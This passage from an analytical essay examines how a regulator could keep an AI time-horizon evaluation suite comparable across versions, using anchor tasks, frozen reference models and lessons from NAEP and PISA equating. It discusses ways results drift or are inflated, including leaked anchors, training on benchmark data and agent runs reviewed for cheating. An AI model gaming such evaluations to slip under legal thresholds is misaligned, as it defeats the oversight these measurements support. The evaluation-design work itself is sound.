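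One option is to use anchors that don't count towards the result. Sweden's college admissions test, the SweSAT, does this with a separate section of 40 questions. Only about 2,000 of the 40,000 to 75,000 people at each sitting receive it, and they cannot tell that it isn't part of the regular test (Laukaityte and Wiberg, 2024, *Impacts of Differences in Group Abilities and Anchor Test Features*). Kolen (1988) notes in *Traditional Equating Methodology* that a programme with separate anchors can publish all the questions that count. A regulator could likewise keep the anchors secret and publish the scored tasks after each revision, so that developers could contest their results.

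### A small copy of the suite

Kolen recommends making the anchors a "mini version" of the whole test, and shows why with two groups of students who are equally good overall. Group A answers 70% of one type of question correctly and 80% of another, and group B does the reverse. Both groups score 75% on a test with equal numbers of each type. But if three-quarters of the anchors are of the first type, group A scores 72.5% on them and group B scores 77.5%, so group B wrongly appears more able.

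If group A were older AI models, group B newer ones, and the first task type security, the regulator would mistake the five-point gap, about 0.27 logits, for progress. A new model with a true horizon of 40 hours would then get an official result of about 58 hours. The anchor tasks should therefore have the same mix of task types as the suite.

Anchors also have to stay the same in everything that affects their difficulty, which for school tests includes their position. The international PISA study of 2003 placed the same mathematics questions in different quarters of its test booklets. *Equating Tests. Part 2* reports that 43.9% of students solved one of them, "Bricks", when it was in the first quarter, but only 30.1% when it was in the last, a difference of 0.6 logits, although its wording was the same. Dorans and Kingston (1982), in *The Effect of the Position of an Item Within a Test*,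 advise keeping anchor questions in the same place in the old and new forms.

For an AI agent that starts every task afresh, the environment matters but a task's position in the suite doesn't. The environment consists of the instructions, the tools, the computer, the scoring program, and the limits on time and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). An anchor task that downloads a software package from the internet may become impossible when the package changes. A regulator should therefore store each anchor with a complete copy of its environment, and treat any repaired anchor as a new task.

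### Which anchors are informative

An attempt at a task tells the regulator little if the outcome was almost certain. In the Rasch model, the information from one attempt is

I = p(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. The information from independent attempts adds up, and the standard error of an estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. An even chance gives 0.25. A 98% chance gives 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much, so a regulator would need 13 such attempts to learn what it could learn from one at even odds. Li and colleagues discarded questions that more than 95% of models' answers got right, for this reason. They also discarded questions on which strong models did hardly better than weak ones.

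An anchor has to be informative for both groups of AI models, because the link depends on the difference between two estimates. Suppose the older models have horizons of 10 hours and the newer ones 40 hours, with equal numbers of each and the same 0.5 logits per doubling. The last column shows how many anchors of each length would give as precise a link as ten 20-hour anchors.

| Human time of anchor | Older models' success | Newer models' success | Anchors needed |
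|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 97% | 67 |
| 1 hour | 84% | 93% | 28 |
| 4 hours | 66% | 84% | 14 |
| 20 hours | 38% | 62% | 10 |
| 40 hours | 27% | 50% | 11 |
| 160 hours | 12% | 27% | 17 |

The best anchors lie between the two groups' horizons. Short tasks would contribute little, even though they are cheap and plentiful. This helps explain why psychometricians have relaxed the idea that an anchor should be a small copy of the whole test in its difficulty. Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, found that anchors with a narrower spread of difficulty than the whole test seemed to work as well as anchors that matched its spread. *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* supports this by showing mathematically that, under several item response models, scores on medium-difficulty anchors correlate best with scores on the whole test. In Laukaityte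 and Wiberg's simulations, easier anchors and a wider spread of difficulty both made the link worse. The anchor's content must still match that of the whole test.

According to the table, fourteen 4-hour anchors are as good as ten 20-hour anchors, and timing four people on each task would take 224 hours of skilled work instead of 800. But 4-hour anchors show only how much the newer models have improved on 4-hour tasks. If the models improved more on long tasks than on short ones, using only 4-hour anchors to link the versions would make the extra improvement look like a sign that the new tasks were easy.

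A regulator with a threshold at 40 hours therefore needs a good share of its anchors near 40 hours. Tasks of that length cost the most to time, and the first version is likely to have the fewest of them. The regulator cannot make up a shortage later, because a new task has no results from the first version. It would have to build more 40-hour tasks than the first version needs, run the AI models on all of them, and hold some back as future anchors.

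### Ten tasks from one family

The rules of thumb depend on each anchor being separate evidence, which is often untrue of AI tasks. METR's 228 tasks come from only 79 families of similar tasks. Suppose ten anchors are variations on one web-security exercise, and developers train their models heavily on web security. All ten would become easier together, so they would give the regulator only about as much evidence of a change as one anchor.

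The formula from the last section for repeated runs applies here too. If the changes in difficulty within a family have a correlation of 0.5, ten tasks count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent ones. Twenty anchors from two such families would count as fewer than four. METR allows for this by giving tasks from large families less weight when it fits its curves. Nguyen and Fithian describe the weighting as based on the square root of family size, so a family of ten counts about as much as three single tasks. By the same formula, that would be right if the correlation were about 0.24.

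Statistical models can also account for families. *An Extension of Testlet-Based Equating to the Polytomous Testlet Response Theory Model* reports simulations in which a model with a term for clusters of related questions estimated the questions' difficulties with less error than a model without one. But a model can't replace missing evidence, so a regulator should take one or two anchors from each of many families. A suite like METR's has 79 families, so all 46 anchors could come from different ones.

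### Screening the anchors

Some anchors will change in difficulty however carefully the regulator chooses them. To find these, it fits the two versions separately, subtracts each anchor's new difficulty from its old one, and looks for differences far from the rest. Suppose ten anchors give differences of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 2.6 logits. A robust z-score shows how unusual each one is:

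z = (difference − median) / (0.74 × interquartile range)

The middle half of the differences runs from 1.1 to 1.4, so the interquartile range is 0.3. Multiplying it by 0.74 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Based on this value and the median difference of 1.2, the tenth anchor has a z-score of 6.3, far beyond the common cut-off of 1.645, and none of the others exceeds 1.4. An ordinary z-score for the tenth anchor would be only 2.6, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

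The regulator then refits the link without the outlier, the tenth anchor task, and the average shift falls from 1.33 to 1.19 logits. In the last section's example, the new AI model had an ability of 1.0 on the new scale, and the legal threshold was 24 hours. The model's horizon would be 25 hours with the tenth anchor and 21 hours without it, so whether the law applied would depend on that one task.

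Testing programmes also check anchors for differential item functioning, where test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly depending on their group. *Effects of misbehaving common items on aggregate scores* (Michaelides, 2006) applied one such check, the Mantel-Haenszel test. It sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, compares the two groups' odds of success within each band, and pools the results. For AI, the groups would be older and newer models. Since most newer models are stronger, few bands would contain both.

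A shortage of AI models limits every method of screening. With 26 different models on each version, the standard error of one anchor's difference is at least 0.55 logits, so a real change of 0.5 logits would produce an observed difference larger than two standard errors only about one time in seven. A tighter cut-off would be no better. Some US state programmes have kept only anchors whose difficulties differ by less than 0.3 logits, but with 26 models that rule would discard more than half of the sound anchors by chance. In Weber and colleagues' simulations, which used two- and three-parameter item response models, the correlation between true and estimated difficulties averaged 0.97 with 500 test-takers but only 0.42 with 25.

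The procedure also leaves room for judgment. *Equating Tests. Part 2* warns that there is no standard way to decide which anchors to drop, and that the order matters because each removal changes the average used to judge whether the others are unusual. In its worked example, removing four of the 28 shared questions moves the shift from 1.02 to 1.11 logits. At 0.5 logits per doubling, that would change a time horizon of 24 hours to 27. The tutorial suggests that several researchers choose independently and then compare their choices. As with the linking method, a regulator would need to set the cut-off and the order of removal before seeing any results.

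### When the outlier is real progress

An anchor may have become much easier because the newer AI models are better at that kind of work. Suppose the tenth anchor is the only debugging task among the ten, and debugging makes up a tenth of the suite. If the regulator drops that anchor, the link no longer reflects the newer models' progress in debugging. The new version's debugging tasks then look easier than they are, and the models get shorter horizons than they should.

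The regulator could write several new debugging tasks, keep them private, and run both frozen older models and newer models on them. This could help show whether the newer models have really improved at debugging. If they lead by about 2.6 logits on the new tasks too, the progress is real and the anchor should be kept. If they lead by only 1.2 logits, as they do on the other tasks, the anchor itself has a problem and should be dropped.

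When it is unclear why an anchor's difficulty changed, keeping the anchor may do little harm. In *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*, Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil (2026) simulated 40-question tests with eight anchors and made one or two of the anchors harder by 0.25 or 0.5 logits. This drift alone made the link more variable but did not bias it meaningfully. Near a legal threshold, though, a smaller bias matters. With mean/mean linking, if two of eight anchors become 0.5 logits harder, the shift falls by 0.125 logits, and a model with a true horizon of 40 hours is estimated at 34.

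### Finding faulty tasks

Some anchor tasks are faulty from the start. These faults can bias the link between versions because they seldom affect both equally, as stronger models run into them in different ways. AI researchers have begun to use item response theory to find such items. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using results from 114 models. For each question, they fitted one curve in which the strongest models nearly always gave the official answer and another in which those models almost never did. They treated the official answer as suspect if the second curve fitted better.

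The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of them had a wrong official answer or no single best one, compared with 3% of the rest. When Land and Bikel set aside the questions with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong official answer. These figures rest largely on the judgments of other AI models, which GPT-5.4 combined into a verdict on each question. Land and Bikel also read flagged questions themselves. They found automatic checkers that rewarded format over substance, and errors that benchmarks had copied from older datasets. One model agreed with the wrong answers 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models, which suggests its developers trained it on the benchmark's data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

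An agent task could show the same pattern if its scoring program rejected a correct but unusual solution that only strong agents find. The method cannot help with tasks that every AI model fails, because a broken task and a very hard one then give identical results. Land and Bikel had to leave out the 8% of questions on which all the generative models gave the same answer. On a regulator's suite, every model would often fail the longest tasks. The best evidence that such a task works is a person's solution that passed the same scoring program. Some of METR's tasks have only an expert's time estimate because too few people completed them. These tasks make poor anchors, however well they match the suite.

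### Choosing reference models

Reference models avoid many of these problems because a frozen model cannot learn a task between versions of the suite. But the regulator has to choose them as carefully as the anchors, and on similar principles.

The carried-over models should come from different developers. Suppose each model's estimate of the shift between versions is typically off by 0.5 logits. Eight models from one developer, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, would give only as much information as 1.8 independent models, and the standard error of their average would be 0.37 logits. Eight models from eight developers, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, would give as much as 4.7 independent models, and the standard error would be 0.23 logits. To check independence, a regulator could do what Land and Bikel did and leave out models until no two have a correlation of 0.8 or more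 between their right and wrong answers.

Most of the reference models should also have horizons near the legal line. At 0.5 logits per doubling, a model with a 10-hour horizon gives 79% as much information about a 40-hour task as a model with a 40-hour horizon. A model with a 2.5-hour horizon gives 42%, and one with a horizon of about 40 minutes gives 18%. A reasonable target would be about ten models, most with horizons between 10 and 160 hours once such models exist. Epoch fixes its scale using two models, but a regulator using only two could not tell if one of them was unusual.

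The reference models should include new models as well as old ones. Suppose the new version has more tasks that require long-term planning, and every reference model dates from before developers trained for that skill. The new tasks will look harder than they are for current models, so current models that pass them will get horizons that are too long. To prevent this, the regulator can run the newest models on the old version before retiring it.

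Every reference model should attempt every task in both versions. Skipping weak models on the longest tasks to save money is risky because the missing results would then depend on ability. In Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil's simulations, the link was nearly unbiased when answers were missing at random, but substantially biased when weaker test-takers left more questions unanswered, even after a standard method was used to fill the gaps.

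### Keeping the reference models working

A model's weights are only part of the agent. The regulator would also have to keep the version of the agent software it settled on for each reference model, together with the tools, the settings and the limits on time and tokens. METR chooses the agent software separately for each model, after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it slightly modified the software it used for most other models when it tested o1 and o1-preview.

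The token limit, which is easy to overlook, can distort comparisons between versions. Suppose the first version allowed 5 million tokens per run, which was enough for its tasks, but the new 80-hour tasks need 20 million. Under the old limit, the reference models would run out of tokens and fail, making the new tasks seem harder than they are. Raising the limit to 20 million might make some old tasks easier, and the stored results would then be out of date. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by setting the limit so high from the start that models rarely reach it.

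Where a model runs can also affect its results. METR looks for a hosting company that runs open models correctly and stably, which suggests that the weights alone don't determine the results. A regulator could run open models on its own computers instead, but it could do this with a closed model only if it had a copy.

METR needs one to two weeks for a single evaluation of roughly 1,000 runs, partly because the infrastructure breaks and people have to review suspicious runs for cheating. At that rate, evaluating ten reference models on two versions, one after another, would take 20 to 40 weeks. Working in parallel and reusing the old setup would shorten this, but replacing anchor tasks with reference models would still take considerable work.

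### Why use both?

Anchor tasks and reference models mostly fail for different reasons:

| What goes wrong | Link affected | New models' official horizons |
|---|---|---|
| An anchor task leaks and developers train on it | Anchor tasks | Too long |
| An anchor's scoring program breaks before the second version | Anchor tasks | Too short |
| Reference models have better agent software on the second version | Reference models | Too short |
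| Reference models run out of tokens on the second version's longer tasks | Reference models | Too long |

If the two links disagree by more than their standard errors can explain, the regulator knows that something has gone wrong and has a list of likely causes. It can also compare each link with a link to an earlier version. Kolen recommends such "double links", in which a new test shares one set of anchors with one older test and a second set with another. For example, a third version of the suite could share some tasks with the second version and others with the first.

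Agreement between the two links is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both links can be wrong in the same direction. Suppose all the anchors are programming tasks, all the reference models are old, and developers have since made their models much better at both programming and long-term planning. The anchors then overstate the newer models' general progress, and the old reference models make the new planning tasks look too hard. Both errors lengthen the newer models' official horizons. The regulator can guard against this only by carrying over anchors from every kind of work in the suite and reference models from more than one generation.

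## How can the scale drift when nobody decides to change it?

An error that affects both links enters the official scale and carries over to every later version. The threshold in the statute is still 40 hours, but 40 hours now corresponds to a higher or lower ability than it did when the legislature chose the number. Psychometricians call this scale drift. It can come from the tasks, the people whose working times define the hours, the test conditions, or the statistics.

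### When an anchor leaks

In the earlier example, all five anchor tasks were 1.2 logits lower on version 2's scale than on version 1's. Suppose someone posts a solution to the 16-hour anchor online, it ends up in training data, and most newer models pass that task. Its difficulty on version 2 then comes out at −0.7 instead of 0.8.

| | Sound anchor | Leaked anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the 16-hour anchor on version 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
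| Its difficulty on version 2 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Difference for this anchor | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Average difference for all five anchors (B) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| New model's ability on version 1's scale | 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| New model's time horizon | 21 hours | 32 hours |

The leak moves the model across the 24-hour line, although its ability on version 2's own scale is still 1.0.

An anchor task that has become easier raises the results because the link between versions assumes that the anchors are exactly as hard as before. Newer models that do much better on the anchors therefore appear more able, and if they still fail many of the new tasks, those tasks appear harder than they are. In the example, the new 8-hour tasks were really half a logit easier for AI than old tasks of the same length, but after the leak they appear to be only 0.2 logits easier.

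Every model tested on version 2 gets the extra 0.3 logits, including models whose developers never came across the solution. This makes all their horizons about 1.5 times too long.

Screening would probably catch this leak, because one anchor is so far from the other four. With 20 anchors, the leak would also raise the horizon only to 23 hours instead of 32. Slow leakage is harder to detect. If similar material in training data made every anchor 0.15 logits easier, no anchor would stand out, the mean and the median would both be wrong by 0.15, and every horizon would be 23% too long.

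The scale can drift without anyone intending to cheat. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours in METR's original suite, the range in which the best models' horizons lay during most of 2025, so passing one or two more of them lengthened a horizon noticeably. Most were security contests or machine learning problems, and developers have commercial reasons to train on both. The resulting improvement is real, but it causes drift when models improve more on the anchors than on the rest of the work the suite is supposed to represent.

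School tests have had the same problem. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain that American students answered in national science assessments in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students knew more science. Questions can also become harder as their content goes out of date. For example, an AI task might rely on an old version of a software library, while newer models have learned mostly from code written for the current one. That would make the newer models' official horizons too short.

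Kolen also describes a more radical response, which Goldstein proposed in 1983. Since some questions always become easier and others harder, Goldstein thought it more useful to compare groups tested at the same time than to track absolute progress. A regulator can't take this advice, because knowing that one model is ahead of another doesn't show whether either has reached 40 hours.

### The people behind the hours

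The people who set the human times will change too, and AI may be the main reason. Suppose the people who timed version 1's tasks worked without AI, but those who time version 4's tasks use it because they no longer work any other way. They finish a task that takes 40 hours without AI in 20 hours, and the regulator labels it a 20-hour task. METR's method places each task by its human time, so a model that succeeds at such tasks half the time gets a 20-hour horizon instead of a 40-hour one. This loosens the law, and each improvement in AI assistants loosens it further. At the extreme, if an AI model can do the whole task alone, the human time is only the time it takes to give the instructions and check the result.

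Anchor tasks limit the damage, because the new tasks' human times don't enter the result if the regulator links the versions through anchors and converts abilities into hours with version 1's conversion curve. But the regulator needs new human times to extend the curve beyond version 1's longest tasks. In the five-anchor example, the new 40-hour tasks had a difficulty of 2.7 on version 1's scale, almost exactly where a straight line would put them. If people with AI help had finished them in 20 hours, the curve would have seemed to rise steeply after 16 hours, and a model with an ability of 2.7 would have had an official horizon of 20 hours instead of 40.

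The regulator could forbid the use of AI during timed attempts, but it would have trouble enforcing the ban on contractors who work from home for a week. The ban might also cause drift in the other direction. People who have relied on AI for years may be slower without it than their predecessors were, and longer human times would lengthen the official horizons.

A better safeguard is to have each new group of people do a few tasks that an earlier group has done, as the regulator does with models. If the new group takes 30% longer on the old tasks, the regulator can correct the group's times on the new ones. This takes more skilled work, and the people must not have seen the old tasks, but without it the regulator can't tell whether the new tasks are longer or the new group is slower.

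### The same questions under different conditions

A scale can drift even if every question keeps its wording. The best-known case is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what schoolchildren know and can do. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that reading results fell substantially between 1984 and 1986 for 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly for 13-year-olds.

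NAEP's officials didn't believe the fall in reading scores. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that neither commercial test publishers nor state testing programmes had seen anything like it, and that students' scores in other subjects looked normal. Officials even considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the students. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they could not rule out changes in how NAEP gave the test as a cause, and they could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

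A panel of 15 experts then blamed those changes. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the school year than the 1984 test and had answered more background questions, which may have hurt the weaker readers. The panel also suspected that the 1984 results had been unusually high. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, disagreed. She thought the fall in scores was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics.

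In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to new samples of students, to separate a difference between the tests from a change in the students. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports the researchers' conclusion that reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The large fall in the 1986 results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, though the researchers said they did not fully understand it. The 9-year-olds' average was 210.9 in 1984 and 211.8 in 1988. The official series, *Student proficiency in reading, by percentile and age*, leaves out 1986.

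The researchers advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after students had answered them in two consecutive assessments. NAEP went further and split into two assessments. Kolen explains that the main one now changes with the curriculum, while the other reuses the same booklets and procedures to track long-term trends. In *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, Mazzeo and von Davier say NAEP's policy since then has been to assume that any change might matter unless there is evidence that it doesn't. In their experience, researchers can rarely predict the effects of context, and can detect them afterwards only if they collected the right data.

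Officials looked into the 1986 results because a large fall in two years was implausible. An upward error in AI testing might escape notice. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the increase from 21 to 32 hours caused by the leaked anchor would look like about two months of normal progress.

An AI agent's software and token limit are part of its test conditions. Suppose the regulator raises the token limit for version 2 so that agents can finish its longer tasks. The three shortest anchors don't get easier, because the old limit was ample for them, but the 4-hour anchor becomes 0.2 logits easier and the 16-hour anchor 0.8. The average shift rises from 1.2 to 1.4, and the new model's horizon goes from 21 hours to 28. The regulator would attribute to the model seven extra hours that came from the higher token limit.

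If better software helps an agent keep notes during long tasks, the agent can do more, and a law about what agents can do should count that. But a model that measured 35 hours with last year's software might now reach 45, while its recorded result would still be 35. The same legal threshold would then apply to newer models tested with the new software and older models tested with the old. The regulator needs to decide whether to hold the software fixed or retest models when it improves. Otherwise the threshold will mean different things for models tested at different times.

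PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, has had a similar problem. In 2015 it moved from paper to computers and adopted a new statistical model. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* (Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2020) reports that Germany's average science score fell from 524 points in 2012 to 509 in 2015, after years of improvement, and that the OECD average also fell, by eight points.

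The OECD had prepared for the change with a field trial in 2014, which assigned students at random to paper or computer and found that the questions were harder on computer overall. It gave the affected questions new difficulty values and used the other questions to link the old and new results. But this assumed that the switch had the same effect in every country. Robitzsch and colleagues concluded from the German data that the move to computers could have severely distorted the trend, while the new statistical model made little difference.

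New agent software could likewise suit one developer's models better than another's, which would make a single correction for all models unfair. A regulator can check this more easily than the OECD could, because it can run the same frozen model on the same tasks with the old and new software. It would need to test models from every major developer, preferably before introducing the new software.

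### Corrections to the analysis

METR's results show how much horizons can change when the models and tasks stay the same. In a March 2026 note, METR explains a mistake that had distorted recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Its software was supposed to find the curve that best matched each model's passes and failures, but it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's slope. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to avoid extreme estimates, but this one made every curve slightly too flat.

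A curve that is too flat lengthens the horizons of strong models. Suppose a model passes 80% of 2-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough for it to fail. Its horizon then depends on how quickly success is assumed to decline beyond 2 hours. The curve reaches 50% at 9.9 hours with a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, and at 12.3 hours with a slope of 0.53. Correcting the slope from 0.53 to 0.6 therefore shortens the horizon by about a fifth. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten horizons instead.

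The correction affects models differently, so no single factor converts old results into new ones. Multiplying the legal threshold by 0.8, for example, would be about right for some of the newest models and wrong for the rest. A regulator that found such a mistake would have to refit every model's results, which it could do only if it had kept the outcome of every run.

The shape of the curve also matters, because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, which AI models occasionally fail. A few such failures make the fitted curve much flatter, which again lengthens a strong model's horizon. To show this, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A regulator would find it hard to explain in court why better results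 produced a shorter 50% horizon.

METR tried several curves that are less sensitive to surprising failures. For recent models, reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A regulator has good reasons to prefer one shared slope for all models. METR's figures imply that this would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% less than the standard method. Switching to a shared slope after the legislature had set a threshold would in effect move the threshold too.

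Errors in the human times also bias the results. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Independent errors like these partly cancel out in the middle of a suite, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggested, but not at its upper end. The longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates, and a model that passes those tasks gets credit for longer work than it did.

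METR estimated the size of this bias in two ways. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other method, SIMEX, adds extra noise to the human times, measures how much the horizons change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. METR considers this figure very uncertain, partly because adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. For the best models, METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

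METR also checked whether public tasks had inflated the results. About 15% of its tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%. But Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks alone, 40% shorter than on the full suite.

METR suspects that the fall, which looks like the result of a leak, just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in machine learning research. On one, which involves training a small chatbot, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. In these tasks, the agent has to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks of that kind. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that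 the model had memorised them.

METR is probably right, but a leak could have produced the same pattern. A regulator would have to investigate each such case, and it could rely less on a developer's assurance when a legal duty depended on the answer.

The table shows how Opus 4.6's horizon varies across these analyses.

| METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
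| All results under 15 minutes changed to passes | About 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these are inside the model's 95% confidence interval, though the last one only barely. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis, and these differences are tolerable for following a trend. But nearly all the reasonable changes METR tried shorten the newest models' 50% horizons, which should worry a regulator. An agency that kept improving its methods would probably keep lowering its results, and each improvement would let more capable models stay below the same threshold. If the law used an 80% horizon, the improvements would often have the opposite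 effect.

### How small errors add up

Every revision adds a linking error, the uncertainty in the link itself. Suppose the shifts implied by individual anchors have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits. With 20 anchors, the linking error is 0.6/√20, or 0.13 logits. If version 5 is four revisions away from version 1 and the errors are independent, their squares add up:

linking error after four revisions = √4 × 0.134 = 0.27 logits

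At 0.5 logits per doubling of human time, a linking error of 0.27 logits is 0.54 doublings, or a factor of 1.45. That error alone could easily make a model with a true horizon of 40 hours measure 28 or 58 hours on the original scale. If each version lasts seven months, the error will reach this size in a little over two years.

Random errors partly cancel over successive revisions, but errors in the same direction add up. The table compares the random error above with a small bias of 0.1 logits per revision, caused by leaked material that makes the anchors easier.

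| Revisions since version 1 | Random linking error (one standard error) | Bias of 0.1 logits per revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.20 | Factor of 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 1.69 | 3.03 |

At the first revision, the bias is smaller than the random error, so a statistical test would probably miss it. By the eighth, it makes every horizon three times as long as it should be. A small bias therefore deserves more attention than its size at any one revision suggests.

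The OECD publishes PISA's linking errors, which it calls link errors. It recalculates each country's earlier average on the newest scale, compares that with the average it originally published, and measures how much the differences vary across countries. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives these figures for comparisons with 2018, in points on a scale that had a standard deviation of 100 when the OECD set it up:

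| Comparison | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2018 | 4.04 | – | – |
| 2003 to 2018 | 7.77 | 2.80 | – |
| 2006 to 2018 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 to 2018 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

The errors do not grow steadily with time. In reading, the 18-year comparison is about as precise as the 3-year one, and the comparison with 2003 is the least precise. The square-root rule applies to a chain of independent, equally precise links, but real links differ in precision, so one poor revision can add more error than several good ones.

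The OECD includes the link error whenever it tests whether a country has improved:

standard error of a change = √(σ₂₀₁₈² + σ_earlier² + link error²)

Here σ₂₀₁₈ and σ_earlier are the standard errors of the country's two averages. If both are 3 points, the standard error of a change in reading since 2003 would be 4.2 points without the link error and 8.9 with it. The country would need to improve by about 17 points instead of 8 before the OECD could call the change statistically significant.

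PISA's link errors are small by the standards of AI testing. If AI models' horizons have a standard deviation of two doublings, as in an earlier example, PISA's worst link error, 7.77% of a standard deviation, would equal an error of about 11% in hours. By comparison, the regulator with 20 anchors has a linking error of 20% after a single revision.

A link error moves all the scores from one assessment together, so it cancels out when the OECD compares boys with girls or measures the spread of scores. It does affect the share of students above a fixed level, so the OECD draws 500 possible link errors at random, adds each to all the students' scores, and recalculates the share each time. A regulator could do the same for the share of AI models above its threshold. However, it shouldn't follow the OECD in assuming that the link error is the same at every point on the scale, because a regulator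 usually has the fewest anchors among the longest tasks.

Link errors can also cover changes of method. When the OECD changed its statistical model in 2015, it did not recalculate its earlier results but included the extra uncertainty in the link errors. This keeps published results stable and shows how uncertain the comparisons between them are, but it doesn't remove bias. If a correction lowers all the best models' horizons by 20%, a wider margin of error around the new figures still leaves them 20% lower. Even a finished link may need revising, and the OECD warns that it may have to adjust the PISA 2025 results as new evidence on their comparability emerges.

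A regulator can avoid a long chain by linking each new version directly to version 1. If versions 1 and 5 shared 20 equally good anchors, the linking error would be 0.13 logits instead of 0.27, but the anchors would be worse by version 5. In the 28 months that four revisions take, the best models' horizons would double almost eight times at the current rate. The newest models would then pass 98% of tasks as long as the original models' horizons, so the regulator would learn little about them from those tasks. The old tasks would also have had four times as long to leak. Frozen reference models don't leak, but the original ones would fail nearly all the tasks that are hard for the newest models.

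This is less of a problem for a law with one fixed line, because the direct link has to be accurate only near 40 hours. The regulator can keep a set of private 40-hour tasks from version 1 and run them at every revision on models with horizons of about that length. Developers will probably keep releasing small, cheap models in that range long after their best ones have passed it, and the regulator can add these to its frozen reference models.

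The regulator should also keep the chain and compare it with the direct link. Suppose the direct link has a standard error of 0.2 logits, because some of the old tasks are no longer usable, and the chain has one of 0.27. If the errors are independent, averaging the two links in proportion to their precision lowers the standard error to 0.16. Comparing the links is much less sensitive as a test for drift. The difference between them has a standard error of 0.33 logits, so it would have to exceed 0.67 to be more than twice its standard error. That is a factor of 2.5 in hours, so a model's time horizon could be 40 hours on one link and 100 on the other before the disagreement was clearly more than chance.

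## How could a shift in the scale move an AI model across a legal line?

An error in the link has a legal effect only if it changes which models are above the line. Suppose a law requires an outside safety review for every model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more, and the regulator is on the fifth version of its suite. The regulator measures horizons of 12, 18, 22, 30 and 45 hours for five models, so two need a review. After four revisions, one standard error of the link was a factor of 1.45. Only the 45-hour model should be above the line if the link has made every result too long by that factor, but four of the five should be if it has made them too short by that factor.

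### Errors that all models share

Measurement error comes from one model's luck on one set of tasks, so it can lengthen one model's horizon and shorten another's. Linking error moves every result on the new version in the same direction, so it cancels out when comparing two models tested on the same version. It doesn't cancel out when comparing a new model's result on the new version with a legal line, because the legislature chose the line using results from version 1.

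Take a model with a true horizon of 16 hours. METR says its 95% confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings. The line at 24 hours is 0.585 doublings above the model's true horizon, or 1.15 standard deviations, so the test will put the model above the line about 13% of the time. After four revisions there is also a linking error of 0.54 doublings. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up:

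total error = √(0.51² + 0.54²) = 0.74 doublings

The line is now only 0.79 standard deviations away, and the chance of a result above it rises to about 21%.

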